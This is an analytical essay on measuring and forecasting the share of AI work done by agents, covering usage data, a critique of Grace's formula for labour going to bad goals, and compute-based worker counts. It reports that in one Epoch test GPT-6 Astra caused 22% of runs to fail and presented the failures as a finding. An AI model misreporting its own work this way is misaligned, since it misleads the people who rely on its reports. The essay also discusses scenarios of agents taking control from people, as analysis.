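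Agents' share of tokens also depends on whether the count includes the tokens a model reads. An agent usually makes a separate request to the model after each tool call, and each request includes the history of the task so far. Suppose a hypothetical agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its ten steps adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 200. The agent reads 95,000 tokens in total and writes 2,000. If the model also handles ten chat requests, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 400 for each, the agent accounts for 33% of the output tokens but 87% of all tokens. A share of output, like OpenAI's, therefore can't be compared directly with a share of total traffic.

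Johnston and colleagues tried to approximate labour more closely by having a classifier estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. They applied it to a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users sent Codex at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests that would take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

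The share of Codex users with at least one long request is useful evidence that people are delegating bigger tasks, but it measures what they asked for, not whether Codex succeeded. It can also rise just because people send more requests. If 1% of requests are long, someone who sends 10 has about a 10% chance of sending at least one long request, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. To convert output into a number of digital workers, a forecaster would need estimates for all the completed work, not just each user's most ambitious request.

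Running time is another possible weight. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of turns a day, which is possible because several agents can work at once. In the week before that date, 28.6% of OpenAI staff had at least five agents running simultaneously at some point, while 67.4% of organisational users never had more than one. Hours are not an ideal weight, because a slow agent counts for more than a fast one that does the same job, and the measure includes pauses of up to 30 minutes.

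### Autonomy in Claude Code

Anthropic's study is mainly about how much people let agents do on their own. It uses records of Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from beginning to end, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, which lets customers build Claude into their own software. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the researchers had to analyse each call separately.

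The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the product, people were giving it harder tasks, and the product itself was improving. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The longest turns are also too rare to be strong evidence about the agent share. If one turn in a thousand lasted 45 minutes and the rest lasted 45 seconds, the long one would account for about 6% of the running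 time.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can have it approve actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. If an agent must be able to act without approval, the agent share of sessions is about twice as high among experienced users, although the product is the same. Some of this difference may exist because people who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start were more likely to reach 750 sessions.

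Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also have given it harder tasks, which would need more correction.

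A shift in the mix of users can change an overall figure even if nobody's habits change. Suppose all of a product's users are experienced and approve actions automatically in 40% of sessions. If new users arrive who run just as many sessions but approve actions automatically in 20% of them, the overall share falls to 30%. A fast-growing product could appear to be getting less autonomous even while each of its users was giving it more freedom.

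The model also affects autonomy, because it can stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The product's design matters too, because users who keep the default settings have to approve every action. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. If so, aᵢ depends on the user as well as on the model and its scaffold.

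For the API, the researchers had Claude judge from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved. It found some human involvement in 73% of calls, with 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for very complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because, in manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it said that no person was involved but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, when an agent checks users' messages for abuse, the record contains human writing, but the person who wrote it isn't directing the agent.

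The records can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff might review an agent's work outside the API before it has any effect. Some of the calls came from safety tests rather than real use. The records therefore don't show that the remaining 27% of calls were free of human control. Still, evidence about human involvement is more relevant than the number of tool calls to Grace's question of who directs AI labour, even if it can't show whether an unsupervised agent was pursuing anything other than its assigned task.

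Sampling individual calls gives more weight to long tasks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but probably a smaller share of tasks. *AgentLogs* (2026), a public dataset of coding agents that run on GitHub's servers, averages 45.6 tool calls per session. If coding tasks on Anthropic's API took as many calls, and other tasks took five each, coding would make up half of the calls but only about 10% of the tasks.

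*AgentLogs* covers more than 550,000 runs, but it is no more representative of agents in general, because GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of them. The models vary more than the products. Claude models account for 56.4% of sessions and GPT models for 17.5%, while the model is unknown for about a quarter.

Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, involving about 235,000 people. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This helps explain how a product with relatively few users can produce a large share of output, although heavy users may be raising this average too.

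### Traffic across many models

Studies by a single developer can't show how use is divided among companies. OpenRouter's records are broader because the service passes requests on to hundreds of models from different developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The researchers couldn't see the text of requests, so they relied on details such as the model, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool.

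The OpenRouter study found several signs of what it calls agentic inference. Reasoning models went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens to more than 50%. The average request, including the reply, grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to more than 5,400. The share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call also rose through 2025. *State of AI*, the study's web edition, adds that a spike in May came largely from a single customer.

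The data don't support Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. A share of tokens can exceed 50% even if most requests are short and simple, because long requests contain more tokens. Most of the signs are also compatible with ordinary conversation. For example, a reasoning model can answer a single question about tax law, and a programmer can paste a long file into a chat window and ask what it does.

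The figures for programming are less certain than they look. OpenRouter classifies only about 0.25% of prompts and replies, all from customers who allow this in return for lower prices, and the classifier reads no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In an agent's prompt, those characters may all be the scaffold's standing instructions.

The business website SaaStr has published more recent figures from talks by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer. *The Real Data on AI Agents* reports that the share of requests to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool call rose from under 5% to over 25% in 12 months. *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* reports that 46% of replies from one leading family of models now end in a tool call, and that agents now use more tokens than people do. The second article doesn't explain how OpenRouter distinguishes an agent's tokens from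 a person's, so the claim about token use is hard to evaluate.

Counting requests overstates the share of tasks that agents do, because agents make many requests per task. If an agent calls nine tools one after another and then answers, it makes ten requests, nine of which end in a tool call. If ten people also ask a chatbot one question each, 45% of the 20 requests end in a tool call, but the agent did only one of the 11 tasks, or 9%.

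Yang and colleagues' study of Comet compares users who had access to the browser for different lengths of time. People who could use it from its launch on July 9, 2025 made nine times as many agentic queries, on average, as people who got access on October 2. But the data end on October 22, so the first group had up to 105 days to make those queries and the second had only 20. If everyone had started as soon as they could, the early users would have made about 1.7 times as many queries per day. Most of the early users also subscribed to a $200-a-month plan, so they are a poor guide to how later users will behave after they have had the browser longer.

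What agents seem to be used for also depends on the product. Productivity and learning made up 57% of Comet's agentic queries, and the most common task was help with course exercises. Software is the most common use of both Anthropic's API and Codex. A forecaster with only one of these sources might conclude that agents are mainly for students, or mainly for programmers.

None of these records cover models that people run on their own computers, and they include little or nothing from the many systems that filter spam, rank search results or recommend videos. SaaStr estimates that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's AI model use, measured in tokens. If agents accounted for half of that 1%, and nothing were known about the rest, the worldwide share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. Narrowing that range means assuming that OpenRouter's customers resemble other users, but they probably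 don't, since they are largely developers who chose a service for connecting software to models.

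## A forecast built on the agent share

Usage records describe work agents have already done, mostly for a few companies' customers. Grace had to guess the agent share to estimate how much future AI labour will go towards bad futures. In her 2023 talk, she combined that guess with three others. She counted an agent's goals as bad if the agent aimed for a future that people would consider bad, or aimed to use all the resources for something else, leaving people none. Her combined estimate, shown on a slide, was 14%, and she gave the inputs aloud.

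She didn't write out a formula. The following one is a reconstruction from the talk, and it reproduces her total:

B = b × [f × c + (1 − f) × t]

B is the share of AI labour that goes to bad goals. The inputs are:

- f, the share of AI systems that are agents (28%)
- c, the share of their own labour that agents direct to their own goals (50%)
- t, the share of tools' labour that agents capture (20%)
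- b, the share of agents' goals that are bad (50%)

Agents direct 0.28 × 0.5, or 14%, of all AI labour to their own goals by controlling their own thinking. They direct another 0.72 × 0.2, or 14.4%, by capturing tools. The total is 28.4%, which is close to f only by coincidence. Half of this, or 14.2% of all AI labour, goes to bad goals.

Grace said she had more or less made these numbers up. She discussed f and b at some length, and chose a middling f because she found most of the arguments ambiguous. For c, she said only that it could be very low if AI systems had to compete to be used, and high if they didn't. She gave no reasons for t, although the labour captured from tools makes up slightly more than half of what agents control.

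The total also leaves out human thinking, because she expects AI eventually to do far more thinking than people do. If AI did only as much as people, 7.1% of all thinking would go toward bad goals. If it did ten times as much, the share would be 12.9%.

### Sensitivity to the agent share

This table shows what happens to B when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay at Grace's guesses.

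| Input | Grace's guess | B if halved | B if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, agent share | 28% | 12.1% | 18.4% |
| c, agents' control of their own labour | 50% | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| t, capture of tools' labour | 20% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| b, share of bad goals | 50% | 7.1% | 28.4% |

The agent share matters least. Raising f from 28% to 80% lifts B only to 22%. When a tool becomes an agent, the share of its labour that agents control rises from 20% to 50%, and half of that 30-point gain goes to bad goals. Each extra 10 percentage points of f therefore adds only 1.5 points to B.

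If f is zero, B is still 10%, which can't be right because a world without agents has nobody to capture the tools. If c is zero, B is 7.2%, which is nearly as odd, since agents with no control over their own thinking could hardly take control of anyone else's. So t must depend on f, and probably on c as well, instead of being a fixed number.

One simple repair, offered only as an illustration, is to suppose that people and agents compete for the tools, and that agents' success depends on how much labour they direct to their own goals:

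t = (f × c) / (f × c + h)

Here h is the strength of people's control over the tools. With Grace's guesses, setting h to 0.56 keeps t at 20%, so B is still 14.2%.

| Agent share f | B with t fixed at 20% | Repaired t | Repaired B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 8% | 6.2% |
| 28% | 14.2% | 20% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 31% | 20.2% |
| 80% | 22% | 42% | 24.2% |
| 100% | 25% | No tools left | 25% |

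With the repair, B more than doubles as the agent share rises from 10% to 28%, but increases by less than 5 points as the share rises from 50% to 100%. Finding out whether agents will be rare would then be more useful than finding out whether they will be a large majority. However, the shape of the curve is an assumption, and people's control over their tools might weaken as agents become more capable.

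Even after the repair, B still depends on how "agent" is defined. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki summary of the case that AI agents threaten humanity's future, gives horses as an example of creatures that are weakly agentic and useful without zealously optimising for anything. Suppose a looser definition counts many such systems as agents, so that f doubles to 56%, but the new agents direct none of their labour to goals of their own. The average c then falls to 25%, f × c stays at 14%, and B falls from 14.2% to 11.4%. B falls even though the systems themselves haven't changed, because agents in the formula can capture the labour of tools but not of other agents, and some tools have been relabelled as agents.

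A forecaster therefore has to use the same definition of "agent" for f and c. Combining a count of tool-using agents with a value of c that Grace chose for goal-directed agents would give a meaningless result.

### From systems to labour

Grace went straight from the chance that a system is an agent to the fraction of labour that is "in agents", which assumes that agents and other systems do equal work on average. If an average agent does r times as much as an average tool, agents' share of the labour is

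f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

With f at 28% and r at 10, agents do 80% of the work. A ratio of 10 is plausible, since organisations' Codex users got roughly ten times as much output from Codex as ChatGPT users got from ChatGPT, although that comparison is per user, not per system. Grace also gives a reason to expect r to be above 1, writing in a 2026 essay that AI agents are worth a lot more than a bundle of tools that a person has to wield.

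Perhaps she meant 28% as a share of labour from the start. If so, with r at 10, fewer than 4% of systems would be agents. The talk supports either reading, and anyone checking the forecast against a registry of products would need to know which one she intended.

The same confusion between counting and weighting affects b. Half of all agents may have bad goals, but those agents may also try hardest to get resources. Grace notes that many goals, such as getting a green card, are short-term and give little reason to take over the world. If agents with bad goals directed 80% of their labour to their own goals, and the other agents directed only 20%, the average c would still be 50%. But bad goals would get 80% of the labour that agents directed to their own goals. If agents captured tools in the same proportions, B would be 22.7%, slightly more than if f were 80% and Grace's other guesses stayed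 the same.

### Averages and worlds

Grace didn't find the 14% very helpful, because it averages over many possible futures. She wanted to know how often bad goals would get more labour than good ones. After making the slides, she replaced the single guesses with distributions and found that this happened in 27% of worlds. The calculation needed one more made-up input, the share of labour that goes towards good futures. That share is much smaller than what remains after subtracting the labour for bad goals, because people spend their thinking on all kinds of things.

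Bad goals could get 14.2% of labour on average and be ahead of good futures in none of the worlds, some of them or all of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the labour that doesn't go to bad goals goes towards good futures. If bad goals get 14.2% in every world, good futures get 25.7% and bad goals are never ahead. If bad goals instead get 45% in 27% of worlds and 2.8% in the rest, the average is still 14.2%, but bad goals are ahead by 45% to 16.5% in 27% of worlds. And if only 10% of the remaining labour went towards good futures, a steady 14.2% would put bad goals ahead in every world.

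The guess for f is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that 28% of systems are agents in every world, or that all systems are agents in 28% of worlds and none are in the others. If t is held constant, the average B is 14.2% in both cases. With the repaired t, the average is only 7% in the second case, because the worlds without agents contribute nothing.

Other forecasters have argued about whether replacing a single guess with a distribution over many possible worlds should change the conclusion. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is probably below 3%, with a best estimate of about 1.6%, and argued that the ordinary average is misleading when the underlying probabilities are so uncertain. In the essay's online discussion, *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter replied that the ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%. Bates had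 used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme values less weight.

The commenter's example was a series of urns with a 10% overall chance of yielding a dangerous ball. In one version, the first draw leads to a 19% or a 1% risk with equal probability, while in the other it leads to a 99.1% risk one time in ten and a 0.1% risk otherwise. A bet on the final ball is worth the same in both versions. The commenter concluded that the spread matters for choosing an intervention only if one knows which draw the intervention can affect.

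That is a good objection to treating a wide spread as reassuring in itself. Grace's distributions are still necessary, because she was asking whether one share exceeds another, and that can't be determined from an average share.

### Objections and replies

To estimate the probability of disaster, Grace lowered the 27% to about 18%, mainly for two reasons. Including other scenarios brought her overall estimate to 19%.

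One reason is that agents with bad goals may want different things. If 30% of labour goes to ten incompatible bad goals and 20% to one good future, the good future has by far the largest single share. Conflict among the agents might not protect people, though. AI Impacts describes how the agents could take control from people without any of them achieving its own goals, producing a future that nobody wants.

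Her other reason is that labour isn't the only resource. People may own the AI systems and collect what they earn. By Grace's guesses, people would also keep 80% of the labour done by tools, or 57.6% of all AI labour, and AI Impacts argues that agents should be compared with people who have help from these tools. One reply in the wiki summary is that more intelligent systems would gradually gain other resources too. But a counterargument listed there is that nobody has shown why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a shortage of other resources.

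Grace is firmer about this in her other April 2026 essay, where she writes that powerful AI agents with their own agendas will get their way, either in one crushing step or in "a trillion small familiar ways". But this claim applies only if the agents are powerful, and much of the 2023 model's purpose was to estimate how powerful they would be.

She also said her argument probably commits the multiple stage fallacy, though she guessed this was fine. The worry is that people who break a claim into many steps and multiply the probabilities tend to get too low a number. They may forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had happened, or avoid probabilities close to 100%. For example, five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%.

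Critics have made this complaint mostly about Carlsmith's report, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises to reach a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070. Soares called 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the premises to superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. As Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the overall probability. This fivefold gap is large, though some of it may be an artefact, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

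Grace's formula is less exposed to this problem because it multiplies shares and adds two routes together, but it can still give the wrong result if its inputs are correlated. Suppose f is 50% and c is 90% in half of all worlds, and f is 6% and c is 10% in the other half. The averages are still 28% and 50%, but the average B is 18.6%. If a high f goes with a low c instead, the average B is 9.8%. The second pattern is plausible, since more agents might compete harder to be useful to people. Her result could therefore be too high or too low.

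In an interview after the talk, Grace first estimated that most AI-controlled resources would serve bad goals in 25% of agent-dominated worlds. She then raised the estimate to 50% because the lower figure made the final results seem too low. Checking a product against an overall judgement is a sensible guard against the fallacy, but the result then partly restates that judgement.

The model also covers only one point in time. Grace mentions the concern that a world where bad agents have little labour today might go badly soon afterwards, particularly since agents with long-term goals would be the ones still accumulating resources decades later. But she thinks it is too strict to call a world unsafe unless someone can explain why it would be fine forever.

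### Later numbers

Grace hasn't published a revised f. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a wiki page she last edited in July 2024, says there is a substantial risk that malign agents will control the future, but finds none of the arguments strongly compelling. It contains no estimates. Her April 2026 essay on cognitive labour has none either, though she says the new labour will probably end up mostly in agents' hands.

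That is hard to get from her 2023 guesses. If "in agents' hands" means directed to the agents' own goals, those guesses give 28.4%. Raising f to 100% would bring the figure only to 50%, so c or t would also have to be higher. If the phrase also includes the work that agents do for their owners, the guesses give 42.4%, and any f above 37.5% would produce a majority.

In the interview, Grace considered worlds where, by 2040, AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. She gave a 70% chance that AI agents in those worlds would control most resources, including through tools, and said the right figure was between 60% and 90%. If agents control more than half of resources in 70% of these worlds, their average share is at least 35%. That is higher than the 28.4%, but the interview question assumed very capable AI and may have covered everything agents control.

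No other forecaster appears to have published a number for f. The superforecasters gave a 90% probability that there will be strong incentives to build agentic planning systems. Carlsmith gave 80%, and the reviewers of his report ranged from 20% to 90%. These are probabilities that an incentive will exist, not estimates of the agent share.

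## Projections from computing capacity and tasks

Other researchers have estimated the denominator of the agent share, which is the total labour AI could supply. Some divide the available computing power by the amount needed to produce one worker's output. Others estimate how much of people's current work machines could take over.

### OpenAI's digital workers

The research organisation Epoch AI published a calculation of the first kind in October 2025, under the title *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It arrived at about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count applies only to tasks that AI could already do. The first part of the calculation estimates how many tokens GPT-5 writes in a day:

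1. From press reports, Epoch estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Around 44% of it runs models for users, and the rest goes to training and experiments. That leaves about 480,000 H100s.
2. Chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch assumes that these achieve 5% to 30% of their top speed, or about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.
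3. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token, with two operations per weight. A token therefore takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. As a check, ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. If business customers who connect to the model directly add a quarter as much again, the total is 20 trillion.

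Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's thinking by about 80 million people. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

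The other exchange rate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI on tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A full working day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The median of 7 million combines both rates.

The top of Epoch's interval is 750 times the bottom. Much of that spread comes from the exchange rate, which ranges from 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day, a factor of 33. The hardware estimate of daily tokens spans a factor of about 10.

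Other estimates divide computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although its median of 7 million is only 70 times larger. The brain-based calculation also assumes that each digital worker runs 24 hours a day. Assuming eight hours instead would raise the count to about 350,000, a twentieth of Epoch's median.

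Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but OpenAI could not fill 7 million jobs with GPT-5, because most jobs include tasks the model can't do however long it runs. The figure is more useful for comparing costs. If GPT-5 can do a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour, the work would cost $1 to $10 instead of $50 to $100.

The estimate of 7 million digital workers also includes output that doesn't come from agents, because the 19 trillion tokens cover everything GPT-5 writes. A chat about holiday plans counts as labour at the same rate as a bug fix. If agents wrote a third of the tokens, they would account for about 2.3 million of the 7 million digital workers.

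### Agents on chips shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) directly estimated how many agents could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027. It defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

Li and Bye begin with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many chips companies can make. In a supply chain study, Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory by value in 2025. Li and Bye convert projected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run.

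Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that there is enough computing capacity to run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same capacity could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls that figure the upper bound.

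These numbers can't be compared with the 2025 figure of 7 million to calculate a growth rate. The earlier estimate covers one company's chips and is meant to adjust for how much work is done per token. Li and Bye cover all the chips made over three years and count hours, regardless of how much an agent achieves in them.

The estimate also can't be used to work out the agent share, because it assigns all of the hardware to agents. Chatbots, training runs, spam filters and video generators would need some of it, and construction delays could keep chips out of use for a while.

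Demand is the bigger uncertainty. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, $1 trillion would pay for only 19% to 38% of that 20%, or 4% to 8% of all the computing power. One reader of the article objected that prices are unlikely to stay at current levels, and Epoch's own measurements show the price of a given level of performance falling by about 47% a quarter. If agents become cheaper, the same revenue would pay for more of them. But if they become cheaper because each chip can run more of them, capacity also rises, and some of the gap between capacity and paid demand remains.

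The number of agents a chip can run depends on what they are doing. A coding agent carries a long history of files and results, which takes up memory even when the agent writes little. Epoch therefore built an index that rates chips on a typical agent's workload. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. The article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, gives the workload as 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request.

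The index is a theoretical estimate of hardware capacity. In a check with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half the predicted load. Epoch also expects growth to slow. The move from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, and the next step should raise it about 2.2-fold. The 4.6-fold growth probably reflects an unusually good year, so extending it over several years would overestimate capacity.

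### Copies of a single model

Some forecasts count the copies of one model rather than the capacity of the whole industry. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person, at 500 words a second. Together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power, because the forecasters expect specialised chips and large gains in efficiency.

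A million copies are far fewer than Li and Bye's 33 million agents, but at 50 times human speed they do as much thinking at any moment as 50 million people. Running nonstop, they match 210 million full-time workers.

The same copies would write about 43 trillion words a day, or roughly 57 trillion tokens. Epoch's exchange rates convert this output to about 240 million workers at human thinking speed, or 7 to 71 million at the rate from METR's software tasks. None of these conversions suits a superintelligent system very well, since it could presumably do things that no number of ordinary workers could.

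A rougher method assumes that a developer will use the chips that trained a model to run copies of it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and writing takes about two. If the chips work equally efficiently at both, and training on D tokens took T days, they can write

3D / T tokens a day

Invented figures of 40 trillion training tokens and 100 days give 1.2 trillion tokens a day. This equals 5 million workers at Epoch's first exchange rate and between 150,000 and 1.5 million at its second.

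This method is convenient because it needs only facts about one training run, but its assumption about the number of chips is hard to defend. A company whose model could do most remote work would earn money from every extra copy, so it would have good reason to rent as many chips as it could. The number of chips in the training cluster would then be a minimum. But rivals would want the same chips, and a government might restrict access to them, so the company might not get many more.

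Summing the copies also assumes that their work can be summed. If a research problem takes twenty steps that must be done in order, a million copies can't finish it much sooner than a few can. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by how well people or machines can divide their work and combine the results. In such cases, the number of workers overstates their labour by an amount that depends on the project.

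### From chips to working hours

McKinsey estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with software agents doing 44% and robots 13%.

To reach figures like these, analysts break occupations down into activities and judge which abilities each activity needs. They compare those abilities with what machines have already demonstrated, then add up the hours. If hⱼ is the number of hours people spend on activity j, and pⱼ is the proportion that a machine could do, the potential is

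Σ(hⱼ × pⱼ) / Σhⱼ

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 20 hours a week entering invoices, 12 hours querying odd payments and 8 hours talking to clients. If software could do all of the invoice entry, half of the querying and none of the client work, the automation potential would be 26/40, or 65%, though the bookkeeper would still have a job with different work.

McKinsey's split has the same form as the agent share, but McKinsey uses "agents" for any technology that automates non-physical work and "robots" for any that automates physical work. A fixed script that copies numbers between two spreadsheets therefore counts as an agent. Under any of the stricter definitions, the 44% includes work that tools could do, so dividing 44 by 57 does not show that agents will do 77% of automated work. Separating the work that tools could do from the rest would require going back to the activities.

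The 57% estimate also measures technical potential, so it leaves out what the software costs, how long a company needs to reorganise around it, whether the law requires a person to sign the result, and whether customers would accept it. Companies could leave most of that work unautomated for decades and the estimate would still be right. The estimate could also rise as soon as a laboratory demonstrated a new ability, even if nobody worked any differently.

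The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 44% of their hours is the work of about 70 million people. The low end of Li and Bye's range would supply twice that many hours. The chips would also serve the rest of the world and do other things, but if the low end is anywhere near right, what agents can do reliably and what people choose to give them will limit how much American work they do by 2028 more than hardware will.

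### Tests on real work

Measurements of work already done are much rarer than projections. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This figure is closer than any capacity estimate to the share of labour that an agent directs, and it covers work the company needed to do anyway.

However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and small errors could change the result substantially. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work. A rater that recognised 90% of that work, and wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the rest, would report 18% plus 8%, or 26%. Anthropic's figure also describes only one company, which has unusual access to its own models, and people may still choose the projects that Claude leads under human supervision. On the wider question, Epoch AI's October 2026 article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answered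 "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. The October round of tests covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

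If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and models probably meet the easy ones and miss the hard ones every time. In either case, a model can meet 65% of requirements on average and complete almost no tasks.

The test also leaves out a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failure on the remaining ones. Epoch tried newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

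The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a paid freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, though the newer models also had better scaffolds.

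### A chain with invented inputs

To get from chips to the human work that agents replace, a forecaster has to multiply several quantities:

labour replaced = capacity × share used by agents × success rate × substitution

Capacity is the work the hardware could do if every attempt succeeded, measured in full-time workers. Substitution is the fraction of successful work that people would otherwise have done. The rest is work that would not otherwise have been done, such as a report nobody would have paid a person to write. Every input in this table is invented.

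| Factor | Central guess | Low | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 million | 30 million | 300 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| Share used by agents | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2 million | 12 million |
| Success rate | 40% | 10% | 80% | 1.5 million | 12 million |
| Substitution | 50% | 20% | 80% | 2.4 million | 9.6 million |

The central guesses give 6 million workers. The estimate ranges from 60,000 with all four factors at their low values to 115 million with all four at their high values.

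The formula multiplies its factors, so the factor with the widest range relative to its size affects the result most. Here that is capacity, which has a tenfold range. Epoch's 2025 interval for OpenAI is far wider, while its 2026 range of 33 to 171 million agents spans a factor of only about five. But the formula assumes agents will always have enough suitable work. If employers will only give them 10 million workers' worth of tasks, raising capacity from 100 to 300 million just leaves more chips idle or used for something else.

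The formula also assumes that failed tasks take up none of people's time. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes checking each task that would have taken an hour, and redoes the failures. The share of time saved is then the success rate minus 25 percentage points. At 40% success, the saving is 15%, and the result drops from 6 million to about 2.3 million workers. Doubling the success rate to 80% nearly quadruples the saving, to 55%, and raises the result to about 8.3 million. Below 25% success, checking takes more time than the agents save, so at the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%, an employer who had to check everything this carefully would do better without them.

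The success rate therefore probably matters most, at least while people still check the work. Forecasters can also measure it, unlike the share of future chips that agents will use. Averages would mislead them here too, because an employer who can predict which tasks an agent will get right can assign only those, as Epoch did with its charts, and save time even when the average across all tasks is poor.

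Substitution has the least evidence. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. That figure covers every kind of AI and doesn't measure how many hours of work were involved.

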